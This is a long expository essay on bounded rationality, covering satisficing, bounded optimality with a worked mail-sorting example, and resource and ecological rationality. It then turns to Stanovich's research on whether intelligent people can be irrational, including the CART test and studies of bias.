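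Satisficing can save a lot of work. Simon tried it on two positions from the middle of a chess game, where eight more moves by each player would allow about 10<sup>24</sup> lines of play. He looked for moves that might lead to a clearly won position and then checked the opponent's possible replies. This left him with fewer than 100 lines to examine.

Satisficing is weak as a standard because it doesn't specify where the agent should set its aspiration level. A seller who will accept one dollar sells immediately and a seller who insists on a million may never sell, yet both are satisficing. One can calculate the best level for some problems, but Russell and Subramanian object that this adjusts only one setting of a fixed design, and that a completely different kind of agent might do better with the same resources. Simon himself allowed that organisms may not use the best shortcuts available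 to them, even given how little they can compute.

### Deciding how long to think

Good suggested that a rational agent should maximise after all, but should include the time and effort of thinking in the calculation. He called perfect rationality "type I" and defined type II rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Suppose one more second of thought would raise the expected utility of the driver's choice at the traffic jam from 6.5 to 6.8, but the delay would reduce her utility by 0.1. She should think for that second. If the next second would add only 0.05, she should stop thinking.

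In the encyclopedia entry *Bounded Rationality*, Doyle (1998) compares this with Simon's distinction between substantive rationality, which concerns the result of a decision, and procedural rationality, which concerns the process that led to it. Simon thought procedural rationality was the more realistic aim. It is difficult to say what makes a process rational, and Russell and Subramanian consider four candidates. They reject perfect rationality because no program can achieve it in any nontrivial environment.

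They also reject calculative rationality, which requires an agent to arrive eventually at the choice that would have been right when it started thinking. Most AI researchers had aimed for this standard. It is achievable, but it allows any amount of delay, so the chess program that takes 10<sup>50</sup> times too long to find the perfect move satisfies it. An essay on the website Edge gives a more urgent example, in which deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car is not much use if the decision takes more than a few seconds. Some researchers proposed restricting AI to environments simple enough that the delay wouldn't matter, but this avoids the problem.

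Russell and Subramanian use the term "metalevel rationality" for their interpretation of Good's type II rationality. A metalevel rational agent performs the best possible combination of computations and action. In chess, a single computation might be looking at the moves that could follow from a position. The agent would perform a sequence of these computations that fits within the time limit and leads it to choose the best move. But it would have to know which sequence to perform, and finding out may be harder than choosing a move. An agent could also meet the definition by luck. A short search might settle on the best move only because it stopped before reaching a line of play that would have led the program to reject that move.

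This leads to a regress. The driver has to decide whether to take the exit, and she can decide better if she first works out how long to think about it. But working that out also takes time, so she should first decide how much time to spend on it, and so on. If she optimises at every level, she never decides whether to take the exit, but if she stops at some level, she relies on a procedure she hasn't checked. Icard reports that many people have concluded from this that limited agents shouldn't optimise at all, and he traces the argument to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle.

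Icard answers that agents needn't calculate the standard by which we judge them. We can say that the driver would do best to stop thinking now, even if she hasn't worked this out herself. If she stops because of a good habit, she meets the standard. The regress therefore rules out only the requirement that an agent justify each of its procedures by further reasoning.

Reasoning about reasoning can still be useful in moderation. Russell gives the example of a chess player who considers a good move and wonders whether to plan for a stupid reply. The opponent probably won't make that reply, so planning for it wastes time. Russell used rough estimates of this kind to control a program's search and got very good results. Russell and Subramanian object that nobody had shown such approximations were the best available.

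Current AI agents have made the problem more practical. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes an agent that monitors a company's cloud computers. When it detects a fault, it may start new machines and run paid diagnostic tools, and the company may not learn the cost until the agent has exceeded its budget. Operating systems usually impose limits from outside and stop a program that exceeds them. Foster argues that an agent also has to manage its own limits, by judging how much computation, money and human attention to use on a decision. This is metalevel reasoning again, and it can be imperfect as long as it improves the agent's behaviour enough to justify the resources it uses.

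### Judging the program

Russell and Subramanian's own candidate, bounded optimality, applies the standard to the agent's program. It is easiest to see how this differs from perfect rationality by writing both as equations, using the same symbols as Legg and Hutter's equation. The value of a policy π is its expected success over a set E of environments, each weighted by its probability p(μ):

$$V(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}p(\mu)\,V_\mu^\pi$$

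The designer supplies the probabilities and the utility function that determines success. The agent doesn't need to contain either of them. A perfectly rational agent has the policy

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{\pi}V(\pi)$$

where "arg max" picks out the policy with the highest value. The maximum is over all policies, including those that no machine could carry out in time.

Now let M be a machine and L<sub>M</sub> the set of programs it can run. Agent(l, M) is the policy that results from running program l on M, including its pauses to compute. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

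$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in L_M}V(\text{Agent}(l,M))$$

This standard is always achievable, because a finite machine can hold only finitely many programs and at least one must be the best. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, which can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs. They do not identify the best one for chess, but of the tiny fraction that play legal chess, one or more will have the best expected results in tournaments.

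### Sorting the mail

They do find the best program for a much simpler agent, a machine that reads handwritten postcodes and sends each letter to a bin. The machine has several neural networks for reading postcodes, and the more accurate ones are slower. It must deal with each letter before the next one arrives.

Three decision rules illustrate the calculation. Each has a quality, which is the expected utility of following its recommendation, and a running time in seconds. The rules are r<sub>1</sub> = (0.2, 2), r<sub>2</sub> = (0.5, 5) and r<sub>3</sub> = (0.7, 7). A program is a list of rules that the machine runs in order. When the deadline arrives, the machine follows the best rule it has finished, and it scores 0 if it hasn't finished any. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the first 10 seconds.

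Suppose the machine runs all three rules in order. There is a 20% chance that the deadline comes in the first two seconds, before it has finished anything. There is a 50% chance that it comes between 2 and 7 seconds, when only r<sub>1</sub> has finished, and a 30% chance that it comes after r<sub>2</sub> finishes at 7 seconds. The machine would need 14 seconds to finish r<sub>3</sub> as well, so r<sub>3</sub> never contributes. The value of the program is:

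$$0.2(0)+0.5(0.2)+0.3(0.5)=0.25$$

We can work out the other programs in the same way:

| Program | Rules finish at | Value |
|---|---|---|
| r<sub>1</sub> | 2 s | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| r<sub>2</sub> | 5 s | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| r<sub>3</sub> | 7 s | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| r<sub>1</sub>, then r<sub>2</sub> | 2 s and 7 s | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| r<sub>1</sub>, then r<sub>3</sub> | 2 s and 9 s | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.21 |

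Several programs score 0.25, and none scores higher. A machine that computed instantly could always follow r<sub>3</sub> and would score 0.7. So even the best program on this machine gets little more than a third of a perfectly rational agent's score.

Good scheduling also helped in a more realistic simulation by Russell and Subramanian, in which a sorter could choose from 40 networks with different running times. When letters arrived every 10 seconds on average, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network, with no extra computing power. The advantage grew as arrival times became less predictable.

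The example also helps explain a stronger claim that Russell made later. He thinks there is no answer to what an agent ought to do when it can't calculate the right action, because "the notion of rational action does not make sense for bounded systems". We can ask only how the agent should be set up to do best on average. Suppose the sorter runs only r<sub>2</sub> and the next letter arrives after four seconds. It scores 0, whereas r<sub>1</sub> would have earned 0.2. If the next letter had arrived after eight seconds, r<sub>3</sub> would have earned 0.7 instead of r<sub>2</sub>'s 0.5. Neither case shows that r<sub>2</sub> was a mistake, since no other program does better over many letters.

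Russell's claim may be a little too strong. It seems to make sense to call an action rational if a bounded-optimal program produces it, although some rational actions will then be obviously bad. Rule utilitarianism, which judges actions by whether they follow the most beneficial rules, has a similar problem, because it requires people to follow a rule even when breaking it would plainly do more good. Defenders of bounded optimality have a better reply than rule utilitarians do. If the agent needed little time or memory to recognise the cases where its program goes wrong, a program that checked for them would score higher, and the original wouldn't be bounded-optimal. The bad actions that remain are ones the agent couldn't have avoided without doing worse elsewhere.

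Limits can also change which behaviour is rational in a game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both cheat. Suppose two players with unlimited computing power know that they will play exactly 100 rounds. They will cheat in the last round because there is no future cooperation to protect. They then have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman about players that are simple machines. If their memory is small enough compared with the number of rounds, they can settle into almost complete cooperation, where both do better than the unlimited players and neither can gain by switching to another program.

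### A better program or a better machine

We can use Russell and Subramanian's example to separate success from rationality by adding a calculation that isn't in their paper. Suppose machine A has so little memory that it can hold only r<sub>1</sub>. It runs r<sub>1</sub> and scores 0.16, the best it could do. Machine B can hold all three rules, but its program runs only r<sub>3</sub>, so it scores 0.21 when it could have scored 0.25.

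Machine B is more successful than machine A, but only A is bounded-optimal, because it gets 100% of the best score possible within its limits and B gets 84%. If intelligence is success and rationality is making the best of what one has, then B is more intelligent but less rational than A, at least in this task. The same would be true if their average scores over many tasks followed this pattern.

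Someone who thinks intelligence and rationality are the same can object that we should also judge intelligence relative to resources, as Yudkowsky does when he compares minds with equal computing power. A would then be highly intelligent for such a small machine. This is a coherent use of the word, though it differs from Legg and Hutter's, and the two quantities remain distinct whatever we call them.

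More seriously, the result depends on where we draw the line between the machine and the program. Suppose B's hardware has a switch that prevents it from starting any rule except r<sub>3</sub>. If the switch counts as part of the machine, then 0.21 is the best B can do, and B is bounded-optimal after all. For a computer, we can usually draw the line by asking what a programmer could change without buying new parts. This is harder for a brain, because learning changes its physical connections. Whether a bad habit makes a person irrational or is just another of their limits may depend on whether they could have learned a better one.

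Russell and Subramanian also have a way to compare programs that depends less on the exact machine. A program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do at least as well as every program on the original machine in all sufficiently complex environments. Computer scientists judge ordinary algorithms similarly. They care much more about how running time grows with problem size than about whether one algorithm is always twice as fast as another.

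Under this weaker standard, a program can be built without knowing how deadlines are distributed. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4, 8, and so on. With the three rules above, no rule can finish within 1 second, r<sub>1</sub> is best for both 2 and 4 seconds, and r<sub>3</sub> is best for 8. On a machine four times as fast, the program finishes r<sub>1</sub> after half a second, runs it again, and finishes r<sub>3</sub> after 2.75 seconds. The best program on the original machine needs 2 seconds to finish r<sub>1</sub> and 7 to finish r<sub>2</sub>, so the new program is never behind, and the fourfold increase in speed makes up for not knowing when the deadline will come.

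### Resource rationality

Cognitive scientists have applied the same idea to people and call it resource rationality. Lieder (2020) starts with the set of all possible minds and narrows it to those that a human brain has enough computing power to run. A resource-rational person uses the best way of thinking in this smaller set. Researchers using this approach assume that people make good use of their limited brains, work out what people would then do in some task, and compare this with what people actually do.

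Icard writes the value of a program as how well it performs minus what it costs to run:

$$V(l)=U(l)-C(l)$$

The cost C is what the agent could have achieved by using the same resources for something else. If we could list every other use of those resources, we wouldn't need a separate cost, because we could look for the best overall plan. The mail sorter has only one job, so its deadline is enough. A brain uses its energy for thousands of purposes, too many to list, so it is more practical to assign a value to the energy or time it uses and subtract that.

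Lieder and Griffiths (2020) argue in *Resource-rational analysis* that this approach can reconcile people's most impressive mental abilities with their apparent irrationality. If they are right, many cases in which a clever person seems irrational are like the sorter's score of 0.25, which looks like a failure when compared with 0.7, although the program is the best one for its machine. This explains why intelligence and irrationality seem to go together in people, but it implies that the irrationality isn't real.

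### Ecological rationality

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer also thinks that people's simple methods are often good, but he puts more emphasis on how a method fits its environment. One of these methods is Take-the-Best. To judge which of two cities is larger, you might first ask whether only one has a football team in the top division. If so, you choose that city and ignore everything else you know. If not, you go on to the next most useful clue. Gigerenzer calls a method ecologically rational when it suits the environment in which people use it. The football clue would be useless in a country where the top teams are not based in big cities.

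Simple methods save effort, and Gigerenzer and his colleagues found that they sometimes also predict more accurately than complicated ones. This "less is more" effect seems to conflict with the standard theory of rational choice, which says that free information can never be expected to make a choice worse. One explanation is that a method that weighs many clues has to estimate all the weights, and with few examples to learn from, it will treat chance features of those examples as patterns. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* reports the traditional defence of the standard theory, which he calls "lore", that the information in the supposed exceptions is never really free because learning it uses resources that were overlooked. On this view, once we count those resources, the agent faces an ordinary trade-off between the quality of its choice and the resources it uses to make it.

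Icard argues that Gigerenzer's findings fit the equation above, because a simple method that beats a complicated one has a higher V. I think this is right about the findings, but a disagreement about optimality remains. Gigerenzer doesn't claim that Take-the-Best is the best possible method, only that it works well and that people use it. Simon, who was more sceptical, thought that the mind's solutions to hard problems tend to be somewhat arbitrary, and that it was a mistake to study them as solutions to an optimisation problem.

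We can also doubt that minds are optimal on mathematical grounds, because finding the best program under a resource limit is often as hard as the original task. Russell and Subramanian could find it for the mail sorter because the sorter is so simple. For harder problems, Icard cites work suggesting that even evolution couldn't reliably find the best program, since it is subject to the same computational limits. *The roots of rationality* discusses several processes that could make behaviour rational, including learning, market selection, and cultural and genetic evolution. If we claim that some habit of thought is optimal, we should be able to say which process made it so and why that process had enough time and pressure.

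### Can any behaviour be made to look optimal?

A critic could object that all these theories make it too easy to be rational. Russell himself says that, with enough assumptions, one can show that people's mistakes come from a program that is well designed for human hardware. In the extreme case, if a machine can run only one program, that program is bounded-optimal whatever it does, because there is no other program to compare it with. If we can invent limits freely, nobody is ever irrational and the word "rational" becomes useless.

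The obvious reply is that we can't invent limits freely. Icard notes that researchers usually measure the resources a program uses in some unit, such as seconds, and multiply the amount by a conversion rate that must be the same for every program. This rules out many combinations of choices. Suppose somebody spends three seconds to raise their expected score from 0.2 to 0.5. That makes sense only if a second is worth no more than 0.1 to them. If they then refuse to spend three seconds on raising a score from 0.2 to 0.8, a second must be worth at least 0.2. No single rate fits both choices, so at least one of them was a mistake. One could still say that the person was busier the second time, but we can check that claim against their circumstances.

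Assumptions about limits can also lead to new predictions. The psychologist John Anderson proposed in 1990 that people sort things into categories in order to predict their features. The ideal method would consider every possible way of grouping the objects seen so far. There are 115,975 ways to group 10 objects and more than 51 trillion ways to group 20, so Anderson couldn't calculate its predictions. He assumed instead that the mind commits to a single grouping and extends it as each new object arrives. The order in which people see the objects makes no difference under the ideal method, but under Anderson's shortcut a misleading early object can affect all the later groupings. Experiments show that order does affect people in this way.

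This is good evidence that people take some kind of shortcut, but weaker evidence that they take the *best* one. Adam Sanborn and colleagues later replaced Anderson's shortcut with a partly random one, which fitted the data even better. Icard suggests that it might also use memory more efficiently, but that would have to be shown separately.

So the objection works only against explanations that add a limit after seeing the behaviour, without measuring it independently or using it to predict something new. The theories also allow for real irrationality. Machine B is irrational because it has enough memory and time to run a better program than the one it runs.

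### Would this be a theory of general intelligence?

Russell and Subramanian suggest that we could think of AI as the study of bounded optimality. There is a simple argument for this. A program that is bounded-optimal for a powerful machine and a very wide range of environments is, by definition, at least as successful across those environments as any other program the machine could run. If any program could make the machine generally intelligent, this one presumably would. So if we had a theory of how to find the best program for every machine, we would know how to build general intelligence wherever it is possible.

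The argument is sound, but it defines the best program without giving a method for finding it. Russell and Subramanian expect that the details of the best designs may be arcane, and that most of them will have to be discovered through learning. For their simple agents, they prove that if each learned rule is within ε of the best rule with the same running time, and the estimates of quality are off by at most δ, then the whole program will be within ε + 2δ of the best one. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.01, it would lose at most 0.04. This result is useful for a mail sorter, but it assumes that someone has already decided what the parts of the program are and how they fit together.

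Other researchers doubt that there will ever be a single theory of bounded rationality. The economist Robert Aumann wrote in 1997 that none existed and probably none ever would. Doyle agrees that the prospects are poor. There are many ways to weaken the requirements of perfect rationality, and mathematical results show that some of the properties we would like are incompatible. People also differ widely in what they are good and bad at. Robin Hanson's view that minds get smart by accumulating many tools also counts against a single theory. If he is right, a complete theory might be little more than an enormous catalogue of programs that work well on particular machines. Icard is more hopeful, but only about a unified way to describe and compare limited agents, which wouldn't by itself tell us how to build a good one.

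If we had the complete theory, general intelligence would be only a small part of its subject. The theory would also apply to most other machines, which are too limited to be intelligent however well we program them. By this standard, a thermostat that runs the best program it can run is perfectly rational.

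## Can people be intelligent and irrational?

If a thermostat can be perfectly rational without being intelligent, perhaps people can be intelligent but irrational. The psychologist Keith Stanovich coined the word "dysrationalia", modelled on "dyslexia", for an inability to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence. In Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought* (2009), he infers that we assume intelligence and rationality go together, because we are surprised when smart people do foolish things.

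According to Scattered Thoughts' *Notes on What Intelligence Tests Miss* (2016), a reader's notes on a book by Stanovich, he doesn't believe dysrationalia is a genuine disorder. Psychologists often speak of a disorder when one ability falls far below what a person's IQ would suggest. Stanovich uses the same pattern to get people to think of rationality as another ability that can lag behind IQ.

Stanovich uses "intelligence" to mean only what IQ tests measure. Some critics of the tests also want to recognise practical, creative or bodily kinds of intelligence. He thinks this makes IQ seem even more important, because people will still associate the word with the tests. He would rather keep the narrow meaning and argue that the tests miss a large part of good thinking.

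### Three parts of the mind

Suppose a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people immediately answer 10 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

Many psychologists explain such mistakes by distinguishing fast, automatic thinking from slow, effortful thinking. Stanovich divides the slow kind in two, which gives three parts of the mind. *"Dysrationalia" Among University Students* (2019) illustrates them with the bat and ball problem. The autonomous mind produces the answer "10 cents" without effort. The reflective mind determines whether the person stops to question it. If she does, the algorithmic mind suppresses the first answer and does the algebra.

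She can therefore go wrong by never questioning her first answer, or by questioning it and failing to find a better one. Only the second mistake shows a lack of intelligence in Stanovich's sense. He thinks IQ tests measure the algorithmic mind, because their questions rarely have an easy, tempting wrong answer and test-takers know the questions require effort. The tests measure how well someone can think when she tries, but not how often she tries. Stanovich calls people "cognitive misers" because they tend to use whichever way of thinking takes the least effort.

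People also need the right knowledge, which Stanovich calls "mindware". Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000. A test always detects it, but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, how likely is she to have the disease? Among 1,000 people, about 50 healthy ones will test positive along with the one who is ill, so the probability is about 2%. The most common answer is 95%. Someone who has never learned to take account of the base rate, which here is one in 1,000, may get this wrong however long she thinks.

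Scattered Thoughts' *Notes on The Rationality Quotient* (2017) describes how knowledge and effort interact. People with too little of the relevant knowledge, or "mindware", have no chance of answering correctly. With a moderate amount, they have to notice that their first answer is suspicious and work out a better one. With enough practice, the right answer comes to them automatically, so they have no wrong answer to override. Some evidence for this last possibility comes from a 2018 experiment, cited in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues, 2021), in which people with greater cognitive ability were more likely to give correct answers intuitively.

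### Which mistakes do intelligent people avoid?

Stanovich and his colleague Richard West told a group of Americans that crashes with a certain German car were eight times as deadly for people in the other vehicle as crashes with an ordinary family car. In this group, 78.4% thought the United States should ban its sale. They gave another group the same statistics about the Ford Explorer, an American car, and asked whether Germany should ban it. Only 51.4% thought so. (The statistics were really about the Ford.)

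This is an example of myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence in favour of one's own side. Participants above the median in cognitive ability showed as much myside bias as those below. Each participant saw only one version of the question (a between-subjects design), so nobody could notice an inconsistency in their own answers.

*On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reported seven studies in which many well-known biases did not correlate with cognitive ability. These included the conjunction effect, which is the error people make about Bill the jazz-playing accountant; framing effects, where people choose differently when the same options are described in different words; and the sunk-cost effect, where people persist with something because they have already paid for it.

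A further experiment found that more able people did avoid some other biases, including belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For example, this bias can lead people to call the argument "everything people smoke is healthy; people smoke cigarettes; so cigarettes are healthy" invalid because its conclusion is unbelievable. The argument is logically valid, although its first premise is false.

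The instructions may explain the difference. In the logic task, researchers tell people to assume that the premises are true and to judge only whether the conclusion follows. In studies of myside bias, they might ask people to rate arguments about abortion without telling them to set their own opinions aside. When people know they should ignore their beliefs, their scores depend on how well they can do it. Without that instruction, they first have to realise that their opinions could bias their ratings.

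A puzzle about three people illustrates the same point. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. But more than 80% of people say that we can't tell, because we don't know whether Anne is married. Stanovich reports that most people can work through both cases if they know they have to, but that people with high IQs are only slightly more likely than others to do so without a hint.

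The logic and abortion tasks differ in more than their instructions, so comparing them gives weak evidence. *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali et al., 2024) reports a better test, in which the same people tried the same questions before and after learning which answers were wrong. Researchers who disagreed designed the test together, in an adversarial collaboration. Some of them believed that questions like the bat-and-ball problem measure only mathematical ability.

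They gave 4,407 people eight such questions, eight ordinary mathematics questions of similar difficulty, and some trick questions that didn't involve mathematics. On the first set, people averaged 2.7 correct answers out of eight. A second chance at the questions they had missed raised this to 3.9. The researchers then used both scores together to predict performance on other tests. For the non-mathematical trick questions, the first score had a weight of 0.48 and the second only 0.08. For simple arithmetic, the weights were 0.11 and 0.55.

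Once people know where they went wrong, the test works more like a mathematics test, as Stanovich's model predicts. But they corrected fewer than a quarter of their mistakes. Failing to stop and think can't fully explain the rest, unless many people didn't bother to try again.

Low correlations can also result from poor measurement. If a test gives somewhat random scores, it can't correlate strongly with anything. Psychologists express the consistency of a test as its reliability, which is 1 for a perfectly consistent test, and use this formula:

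$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}_1\times\text{reliability}_2}$$

In Burgoyne and colleagues' data, a test of base-rate neglect had a reliability of 0.46 and a test of pattern-finding had one of 0.81. The two tests correlated at 0.33. Dividing this by the square root of 0.46 × 0.81 gives a true correlation of about 0.54.

Many of the early studies also used only university students, whose ability varies less than the general population's, which reduces correlations further. Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, acknowledge both problems. They put the correlations for probabilistic and scientific reasoning at about 0.20 to 0.35, and think even the corrected figures leave plenty of room for intelligent people to be irrational.

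### A test of rationality

In 2016 Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak published the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, or CART, in their book *The Rationality Quotient*. It has 20 subtests. Some measure reasoning about probability or scientific evidence, and some measure resistance to biases such as framing and overconfidence. Others measure useful knowledge, such as financial literacy, or "contaminated mindware", such as superstitions and conspiracy theories. Four questionnaires about thinking styles don't count towards the total score.

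The full test takes up to three hours. Stanovich and his colleagues gave it to 350 paid volunteers in a laboratory and 397 people online. They also gave 372 university students a short form, which contains 11 of the 20 subtests, according to *Associations among the Subtests*, a summary of one of the book's chapters.

When Hale (2016), in *Rationality Quotient*, interviewed Stanovich, he gave these correlations between the subtests and intelligence:

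| What the subtest measures | Correlation with intelligence |
|---|---|
| Probabilistic reasoning, scientific reasoning, resisting intuitive answers, financial literacy | about 0.50 or higher |
| Avoiding overconfidence | 0.38 |
| Avoiding myside bias | 0.38 |
| Rejecting conspiracy theories | 0.34 |
| Avoiding framing effects | 0.28 |
| Judging expected value | 0.21 |
| Waiting for a larger sum of money | 0.06 |

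The earlier studies found no correlation between myside bias and ability, so 0.38 is a considerable change. This may be partly because the CART compares each person's ratings of arguments with their own opinions. Stanovich and his colleagues note that more able people are better at noticing the structure of a test when they see all of it, which can raise the correlation.

The last row isn't clear evidence that intelligence and rationality are separate, because a preference for money now isn't obviously irrational. Instrumental rationality takes a person's goals as given, and she might simply care more about the present. To deal with this, the CART scores answers against the interest rates on short-term loans. If she could borrow $100 for a month and repay $105, she would be foolish to take $100 now instead of $120 in a month, however impatient she is. This is a good argument about people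 who can borrow at that rate, but others may have sensible reasons for taking the $100 now.

Scattered Thoughts raises a different problem. The CART should measure what people typically do, but anyone who has studied probability can see what many of its questions are about. People who can use the right formula in a test may not think of using it in ordinary life. If the CART gives too many hints, it will measure the algorithmic mind more than Stanovich intended, and its correlation with intelligence will be too high.

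### How much is left to measure?

The online volunteers also took a short intelligence test made up of analogies, antonyms and a word checklist. Their scores on it had a correlation of 0.695 with their total scores on the CART, so the two measures share about 48% of their variance (the square of the correlation).

Ritchie (2017), in *Review of: The Rationality Quotient*, thought this refuted the claim that IQ tests ignore rationality. He expected the overlap to grow with a fuller intelligence test and better statistics. He warned against the "jangle fallacy", the assumption that two tests measure different things because they have different names. He argued that anyone who introduces a new test should show that it predicts something important that the old one doesn't. The preface to *The Rationality Quotient* says that the book isn't concerned with this.

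Stanovich had anticipated this kind of objection. He told Hale that he was trying to measure something that matters in its own right, not to build a better intelligence test or improve on the predictions of existing ones. According to Scattered Thoughts, the book even says it would be welcome if the CART measured only intelligence, because its questions have more obvious practical uses than obscure vocabulary. The book also points out that reading comprehension correlates with IQ at 0.6 to 0.7, yet we still find it useful to identify intelligent people who read badly.

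If intelligence and CART scores both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.695 implies that about 3% of people with an IQ of 130 would score below average on the CART. The figure would be about 12% for the short form, whose correlation with intelligence was 0.50, and about 28% for the framing subtest alone. Some of these people would score low only because they had a bad day. So few highly intelligent people seem to be irrational in general, though many probably have a particular weakness. Stanovich made a stronger claim in 2009, that people with high IQs were no less likely to be cognitive misers.

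The comparison with dyslexia doesn't fully answer Ritchie, since he accepted that there was room for smart people to do stupid things. He questioned whether the rest of the variance matters. There is some evidence that it does. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which a test of decision-making predicted bad life outcomes even after the researchers controlled for intelligence.

It is harder to show that the leftover variance reflects a single ability called rationality. Burgoyne and colleagues tested 331 young adults, about half of whom had never been to college. Their statistical method estimated what several tests had in common, which removes much of the random error in each one. The correlation between rationality and intelligence was 0.54, and a model that treated them as the same thing fitted significantly worse. The rationality tests also shared some variance that intelligence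 didn't explain.

However, this common factor came from only three tests and mostly reflected probabilistic reasoning. The researchers had to leave out a fourth test because people who did better on everything else did worse on it. It resembled the disease question, and the correct answer in one case was 67%. Perhaps the more able participants understood that the medical test was 99.5% accurate and gave that figure, while others guessed 50%, which is closer to 67%.

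*Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* (Dolan, 2025) reports contrary evidence from Timothy Bates, who analysed data from 1,570 twins and found that adding a separate rationality factor explained the data no better than general intelligence alone. He concluded that irrationality, "far from being what IQ tests miss", is one of the best available measures of IQ. But his only measure of rationality was a few questions like the bat and ball problem. Meyer and colleagues found that such questions correlate at 0.88 with mathematical ability after correcting for measurement error, and they needed longer tests and nearly three times as many people to detect that the questions measure something different from mathematical ability. We can also infer little from Bates's result about myside bias or framing, where the correlations are much lower.

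Research on decision-making has produced a similar disagreement. According to *General Mental Ability and Decision-Making Competence* (2019), a standard test of decision-making is "largely indistinguishable" from general intelligence in practice, though the two are distinct in theory. But *Independent of IQ, "Decision Acuity" Predicts Broad Range of Decision-Making Abilities* (Neuroscience News) describes a study of adolescents and young adults that found a general decision-making factor distinct from IQ. The choice of tasks may explain much of the disagreement. In *The heuristics-and-biases inventory*, Berthet and de Gardelle (2023) reviewed 108 studies of 41 biases and still considered it an open question whether rationality is one thing or several.

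### From people to agents in general

Anything the CART measures that IQ tests miss may still be part of intelligence. In *Individual Mental Abilities vs. the World's Problems* (2018), the psychologist Jonathan Baron defines intelligence as a set of general traits that help people achieve their goals, whatever those are, and includes dispositions such as perseverance and open-mindedness. On this definition, someone who never questions her first answer is less intelligent than her IQ suggests. In *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (2023), Stanovich and Toplak instead call rationality the broader concept, because it requires both intelligence and good thinking dispositions. Baron could accept all their data and keep his definition. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence supports his usage, because it counts only success at achieving goals.

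Correlations between intelligence and rationality among people are also a poor guide to other agents. If everybody made a certain mistake equally often, it couldn't correlate with intelligence, but an agent much more intelligent than any human might still avoid it.

The conflict in Stanovich's model may also be limited to minds that evolved as ours did. Our ancestors presumably evolved quick automatic responses long before anyone could do algebra, and the slower abilities had to work alongside them. An agent designed all at once might have no intuitive answer of "10 cents" to suppress. But any agent that can choose how long to think has to decide when a quick answer is good enough. A chess program that stops searching too early makes much the same mistake as a person who doesn't check her sum. A machine could therefore be good at thinking but bad at deciding when to think, even if it doesn't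 share our particular biases.

Even in people, intelligence and rationality can't be cleanly separated into what is inborn and what is learned. One reply to Wei Dai was that intelligence is inborn and rationality is learned. The New York Times' *The Difference Between Rationality and Intelligence* (2016) says that training can improve rationality but not intelligence, and describes two studies of training against biases, each with more than 200 people. But Bates found that the rationality scores in his study were strongly heritable, and one of his intelligence tests was of vocabulary, which everyone has to learn.

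## Is rationality a force at work in a system or a description of it?

Stanovich's model treats rationality as a process inside a person, in which the reflective mind interrupts a first answer and the person does better as a result. Other writers call people or machines rational without making any claim about what happens inside them. The difference matters for whether a system can have intelligence or rationality without the other, because a system can lose a part and otherwise keep working, but a description of the system is not a part it could lose.

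Suppose a woman at a bus stop reads that her route is closed and walks to the railway station, and somebody explains that she did so because she is rational. "Rational" might refer to a cause, some process in her that compared the options and chose walking. If so, we should be able to find the process, and she would behave differently if we disabled it. It might refer to a law that anyone who reliably gets to work has to respond to such evidence in roughly this way, whatever goes on inside them. Such a law should also hold for people and machines that don't exist yet. Or "rational" might be a label that observers use because they predict her well by assuming she will do the sensible thing. A label only has to summarise her behaviour more briefly than a list of her movements would.

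### Explaining an act by its reasons

Philosophers of history argued about this in the 1950s and 1960s. Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), held that explanations in history and physics have the same structure. One of his examples comes from John Dewey, who was washing up when he noticed soap bubbles growing out from under hot glasses he had placed upside down on a plate. Particular facts, such as the temperature of the glasses, and general laws about how gases expand together imply that the bubbles will grow.

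Hempel wanted to explain human acts in the same way, whereas William Dray thought that they needed a different kind of explanation. *Dray on Rational Explanation* (1966) sets out both schemas, which for the woman at the bus stop would be:

| Hempel | Dray |
|---|---|
| She was in a situation of kind C. | She was in a situation of kind C. |
| She was a rational agent at the time. | |
| Any rational agent in a situation of kind C will probably do x. | In a situation of kind C, the thing to do is x. |
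| Therefore, she did x. | Therefore, she did x. |

Dray believed that we understand an act when we see that it was appropriate. His general premise is therefore a norm, which Patten contrasts with the empirical law in Hempel's version. Hempel objected that a norm can't explain what anybody actually does. Walking was appropriate for everyone at the bus stop, but some may have kept waiting. To explain why this woman walked, we have to add that she tends to do what is appropriate.

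Hempel seems to be right about this, though people often use "rational" to judge an act against a standard, as Dray's schema suggests. *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018) finds the same use in AI, where researchers who call a system rational are comparing it with a benchmark. But we can know that a system meets a benchmark without knowing how it does so.

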